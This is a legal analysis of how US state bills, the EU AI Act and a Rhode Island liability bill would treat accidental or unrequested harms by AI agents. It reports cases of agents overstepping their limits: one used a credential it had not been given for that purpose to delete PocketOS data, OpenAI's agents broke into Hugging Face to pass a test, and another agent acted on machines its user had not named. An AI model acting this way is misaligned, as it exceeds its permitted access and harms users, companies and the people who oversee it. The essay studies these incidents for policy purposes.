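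Under SB 1047, the conduct still had to match a crime in California's Penal Code. Deaths meet that requirement fairly easily because the code includes involuntary manslaughter. If many hospital patients died because an agent missed an obvious alert and stopped their pumps, SB 1047 would have counted those deaths, but SB 53's list of crimes doesn't cover them.

The change would have been smaller for deletions. Vandalism requires malice, and California's computer crime law requires knowledge, so the clause would probably have covered an agent that wiped systems it knew it had no permission to touch. California punishes reckless damage to property only through narrower offences, such as recklessly causing a fire. An agent that wiped live servers because it overlooked a label, even an obvious one, would still have fallen outside the clause.

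The bill's category of "other grave harms" did not require a crime. If an agent disabled a region's emergency phone lines by mistake and hundreds of people died, the Attorney General could have argued that this was a grave harm to public safety. A developer would have replied that courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, which here were weapons, attacks and crimes. Lost commercial data would have fit the category poorly either way, because it threatens businesses more than public safety.

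### The RAISE Act as New York first passed it

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version the legislature passed in June 2025, set its thresholds at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of "damages to rights in money or property". Unless a weapon of mass destruction was involved, the harm had to come from a model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and whose conduct was equivalent to a crime in New York's Penal Law that requires one of the three mental states.

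Morgan Lewis says SB 1047 inspired the New York bill, which probably explains the bill's use of "gross negligence". California's Penal Code uses that term for some deaths caused by driving, but New York's general definitions of mental states do not include it. Section 15.05, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Culpability; definitions of culpable mental states* (2014), defines four: intention, knowledge, recklessness and criminal negligence. A New York court opinion on Open Casebook explains that the last two differ in whether the person is aware of the risk.

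A developer could have argued that no New York crime "requires gross negligence", so those words added nothing to the bill. The argument would probably have failed, because criminal negligence is by definition a gross failure of care and courts are reluctant to read part of a statute as having no effect. Even if it had succeeded, crimes of recklessness would still have counted.

New York has a homicide offence for each of these mental states. Recklessly causing a death is a class C felony under section 125.15 (New York State Senate, *Manslaughter in the second degree*), and causing a death through criminal negligence is a class E felony under section 125.10 (*Criminally negligent homicide*). An agent that killed 120 patients because it missed an obvious alert would therefore probably have met the original RAISE Act's definition.

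Criminal negligence is also the easiest of these mental states to apply to a machine. A court would ask what a reasonable person with the agent's information would have noticed, and would not have to decide whether software can be "aware" of a danger or "consciously" disregard one. In cases of death, it would have mattered much less whether a court imagined a human in the agent's place or looked for intent in the agent itself.

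### Property and data in New York's criminal code

New York punishes reckless damage to property more widely than California does. The New York State Senate's *Criminal mischief in the fourth degree* (section 145.00) makes it a crime to recklessly cause more than $250 of damage to someone else's property. More serious grades require intent, as in Public.Law's *Criminal mischief in the second degree*. But the original RAISE Act did not require a serious crime, and a misdemeanour is a crime in New York. The fourth-degree offence could therefore have met the Act's requirement for a crime in a $1 billion catastrophe.

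According to FindLaw's *Reckless endangerment of property*, New York also punishes creating a substantial risk of such damage, although a critical harm required actual damage. The criminal mischief offence has no version for criminal negligence, so an agent that destroyed property because it missed an obvious warning would not have met the definition. An agent that recorded the warning and went ahead might have.

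This offence is harder to apply to a deletion because New York has separate crimes for destroying computer data, and those require intent. The New York State Senate's *Computer tampering in the fourth degree* (section 156.20) covers a person who uses or accesses a computer without authorization and intentionally alters or destroys someone else's data. If the damage exceeds $50,000, tampering can be a class C felony under section 156.27, *Computer tampering in the first degree*. A developer could argue that the legislature chose not to punish reckless deletion. The counterargument is that section 145.00 refers to "property" without excluding data, and a court could accept either argument.

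The PocketOS deletion might have matched computer tampering if the loss had reached $1 billion. The agent used a token it had not been given for that purpose, and it meant to delete a volume. It later claimed to have thought that only test data was at risk, but the test data also belonged to PocketOS. A person who deliberately destroys one set of a company's data, mistaking it for another, has arguably still destroyed that company's data intentionally.

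That person would have a defence under section 156.50 (New York State Senate, *Offenses involving computers; defenses*) if she had reasonable grounds to believe she had the right to destroy the data. Criminal mischief has a similar limit. Both are stricter than California's rule for theft, where an honest belief can be enough even if it is unreasonable. An agent told to clear out "everything" in a cluster might reasonably have included the live systems there, but one told to find duplicate articles had no reasonable ground for deleting the operating system.

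The table compares only the crime-analogy clauses, not those on cyberattacks, evading control or other grave harms. The comparison is based on three assumptions: nobody was supervising the agent, 120 deaths count as "mass casualties" under SB 1047, and a log entry can stand in for a person's awareness.

| Event | SB 53 | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 patients die because the agent missed an obvious alert | No | Yes | Probably |
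| 120 patients die after the agent noted that some might | Probably, as murder | Yes | Yes |
| $2 billion of data lost because the agent missed an obvious label | No | No | No |
| $2 billion of data lost after the agent noted that the systems might be live | No | Probably not | Arguably |
| $2 billion of data lost after the agent noted that the systems were live and off limits | Almost certainly not | Probably | Probably |

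New York's 2026 amendment adopted California's four crimes, but one of them, assault, is broader in New York. Section 120.00 of the Penal Law treats recklessly causing physical injury as assault, while California's definition requires an attempt to use force. The technician who knowingly stopped 60 patients' pumps to finish an upgrade may not have committed assault in California, but she probably would have in New York if she consciously disregarded the danger. The same statutory sentence could therefore cover an agent's conduct in New York but not in California, if each state's courts use their own definition of assault.

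### Reporting behaviour that no user requested

The original RAISE Act also required developers to report some events that fell far short of a catastrophe. One kind of "safety incident" was a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but it did not have to hurt anyone or cause a minimum amount of financial damage. A developer had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services.

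Agents constantly take small steps that users have not specifically requested, such as opening a file, so evidence of increased risk would have been the main thing separating reportable events from ordinary ones. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a user's request, and their reasoning showed that they would break into another company's systems to pass a test. If the original act had been in force, OpenAI would have had little basis for arguing that the attack was not reportable.

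Accidental deletions would have been harder to judge. A developer could say that an agent clearing test servers was acting on a request and picked the wrong servers, or that deletions at the rate it already expected were not evidence of an *increased* risk. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly went beyond its request when it substituted three virtual machines for the ones its user had named. Whether this showed a greater risk of catastrophe would have depended on how earlier models behaved in similar situations.

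SB 1047 had an almost identical category, but the incident itself had to increase the risk of a critical harm. In New York, it only had to be evidence that the risk had increased. Wiping one customer's database doesn't make a later disaster more likely, but it can reveal a flaw that might cause one. New York's wording was therefore better suited to learning from accidents.

Governor Hochul signed the New York bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the whole article and adopted California's narrower categories of incident. New York developers will no longer have to report unrequested behaviour only because it is evidence of a greater risk.

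### Europe's test of results and Rhode Island's test of care

The European Union's AI Act doesn't compare the system's conduct with a human crime. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
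- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An accident can therefore be a serious incident, and one death is enough, whether or not someone was supervising the system. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the authorities.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, applies this definition to models. A company that signs must send its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. If an agent's error killed one hospital patient in Europe, the developer would have ten days to report it. SB 53 would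 require a report of the same death only if it resulted from loss of control or another listed kind of incident.

The European wording leaves the meaning of "serious" open to dispute. The loss at the 4,000 firms would qualify under almost any reading. PocketOS's lost weekend might not, especially since Railway later recovered the data. But this dispute is about the size of the harm, which investigators can measure, rather than what an agent "knew".

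Rhode Island's H 5224, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would have made developers of the largest models strictly liable for some injuries, meaning that they would have to pay however careful they had been. The model's conduct had to meet "the elements of negligence or any intentional tort or crime" as if an adult of sound mind had acted the same way. Ordinary carelessness was enough, even without a crime, so the bill would have covered accidents that even the original RAISE Act left out.

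The bill gave the developer a defence for a "capabilities failure" if the same conduct by a human would not have been negligent, an intentional tort or a crime. For example, the defence would apply if a diagnostic model missed a tumour that most doctors would also miss. This defence largely repeated the bill's first condition, because a patient who could not show conduct equivalent to negligence already had no claim under the bill. A separate defence protected a developer whose model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job.

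The bill protected only people who were not using the model, so it would have given Lemkin and Crane no claim for their own losses. It also applied only if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. As accidental deletions became better known, users would have found it harder to say that they could not have anticipated one, and developers could have escaped strict liability more often. Greater awareness has the opposite effect under SB 53, because well-known small accidents help make a large one foreseeable. A House committee recommended holding H 5224 for further study, and it did not become law in 2025.

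### Civil claims when an agent acts alone

An accident outside SB 53's definition can still lead to a lawsuit. California's general negligence rule makes people and companies responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. AB 316, signed in October 2025, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

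The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which such a defence had succeeded. Its main example was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

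If the hosting company's customers sued over the wiped servers, neither the company nor the model's developer could avoid liability by saying that the agent had acted on its own. The customers would still have to prove their case, since AB 316 doesn't presume that anyone was careless. A developer could show that it had tested the model well or that the hosting company had given the agent far too much access. Contracts might also limit what customers could recover, and California courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses.

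Under SB 53, therefore, an agent's conduct counts as a cyberattack or as equivalent to a crime only if the agent was unsupervised, whereas in a civil claim the lack of supervision excuses nobody and may be evidence that someone was careless.

### Whether accidents should count

Some would leave accidents out of catastrophic-risk laws because ordinary liability already covers them. In discussing AB 316, the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that the threat of a negligence claim gives companies a financial reason to test and monitor their systems. This supports the argument, though the committee did not make it. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, doubts that this threat is enough for catastrophes. Compensation for a large disaster could bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance, so a company has too little reason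 to prevent harm it could never pay for.

Weil proposes strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages. Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, opposes the New York bill but also describes serious problems with lawsuits over AI. Victims may struggle to prove that the harm was foreseeable, what caused it, or what standard of care applied. Frazier would prefer federal regulation. Both accounts weaken the claim that liability makes other rules unnecessary. A lawsuit also usually comes after the loss, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to publish their assessments by the time they release a model. The liability argument is much stronger for deletions that cost a few thousand dollars, because the developer could easily pay for those.

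Another objection is that officials would receive too many reports. Frazier warns that attorneys general lack staff and technical expertise, although he was writing about enforcing the RAISE Act in general. If an agent destroyed data at ten firms a day, a duty to report every deletion would produce 3,650 reports a year from that agent alone. Zvi, who supported the original RAISE Act, rejects the complaint that reporting would burden developers, noting that a report could be as short as two sentences. Officials would still have to read every report, however. Setting a minimum loss or allowing periodic summaries of similar cases would address the burden on both developers and officials.

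Another argument for excluding accidents is that these laws exist for new dangers. SB 1047's findings refer to "novel threats", with weapons of mass destruction and cyber-offensive capabilities as examples, while businesses have been losing data to faulty software for decades. Google DeepMind's researchers similarly leave mistakes out of their safety plan and expect standard engineering to deal with them.

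Weil replies that nobody yet knows how to build highly reliable frontier AI systems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also warns of "cascading failures" if people rely on AI in critical infrastructure without enough oversight. Losing a database is an old kind of harm, but the PocketOS agent caused it in a new way, by searching for a credential and using it to get past an obstacle. Ordinary precautions could have stopped that deletion, so DeepMind's researchers may be right about the remedy. But a developer has to recognize a risk before it can apply the remedy, and SB 53 is meant to make developers look for these risks.

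The most direct argument for including accidents is that victims suffer the same harm whether or not it was intended. Weil wants developers to pay even if no one can prove they broke a safety rule, and the European definition also doesn't depend on intent. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025), the Senate sponsor of the original RAISE Act, compared AI safety rules to seatbelts and airbags, which mostly protect people in accidents.

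DeepMind's categories suggest that equal harms can need different kinds of prevention. Better labels on live servers might stop an agent that mistakes them for test machines, but would not stop one that reads the label and wipes the server anyway. This is a good reason to ask developers what kind of failure occurred, but a weaker reason to let them leave one kind out of their risk assessments.

If accidents don't count, a developer also has an incentive to call an event an accident. A similar worry motivated AB 316. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy supported that bill, arguing that companies should not avoid responsibility with a "specious legal argument" about their product's autonomy. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, fearing that courts might exclude evidence about an AI system that was relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of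 others.

Both concerns are reasonable, because some events are accidents and a developer needs to be able to show it. But outsiders can rarely check a claim that an event was accidental. Early coverage suggested that OpenAI's agents had not known they were hacking Hugging Face, and only the agents' own reasoning, published weeks later, showed that they had. SB 1047 would have helped investigators by requiring developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to it.

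Small accidents can also reveal how a large one might happen. Zvi welcomed the prospect of developers recording and disclosing safety incidents. Weil would also impose punitive damages for limited harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. Frazier warned that ever-longer reports on tests before release could become "accountability theatre". Companies could also produce incident reports that satisfy a rule but give readers little to learn from.

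The arguments for including accidents are more persuasive for a duty to report than for a ban. The original RAISE Act used a single definition of critical harm for both. It prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A developer facing such a ban has good reason to want a narrow definition. Filing a short confidential report is a much smaller burden, even if the event turns out to be harmless.

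A legislature could therefore reserve the heaviest duties for the four crimes and add a separate duty to report destructive actions that nobody authorized and that cause losses above a modest threshold, such as $1 million. A developer could then report a wiped database within days and investigate afterwards whether its agent had made a mistake, misread an instruction or ignored a warning.
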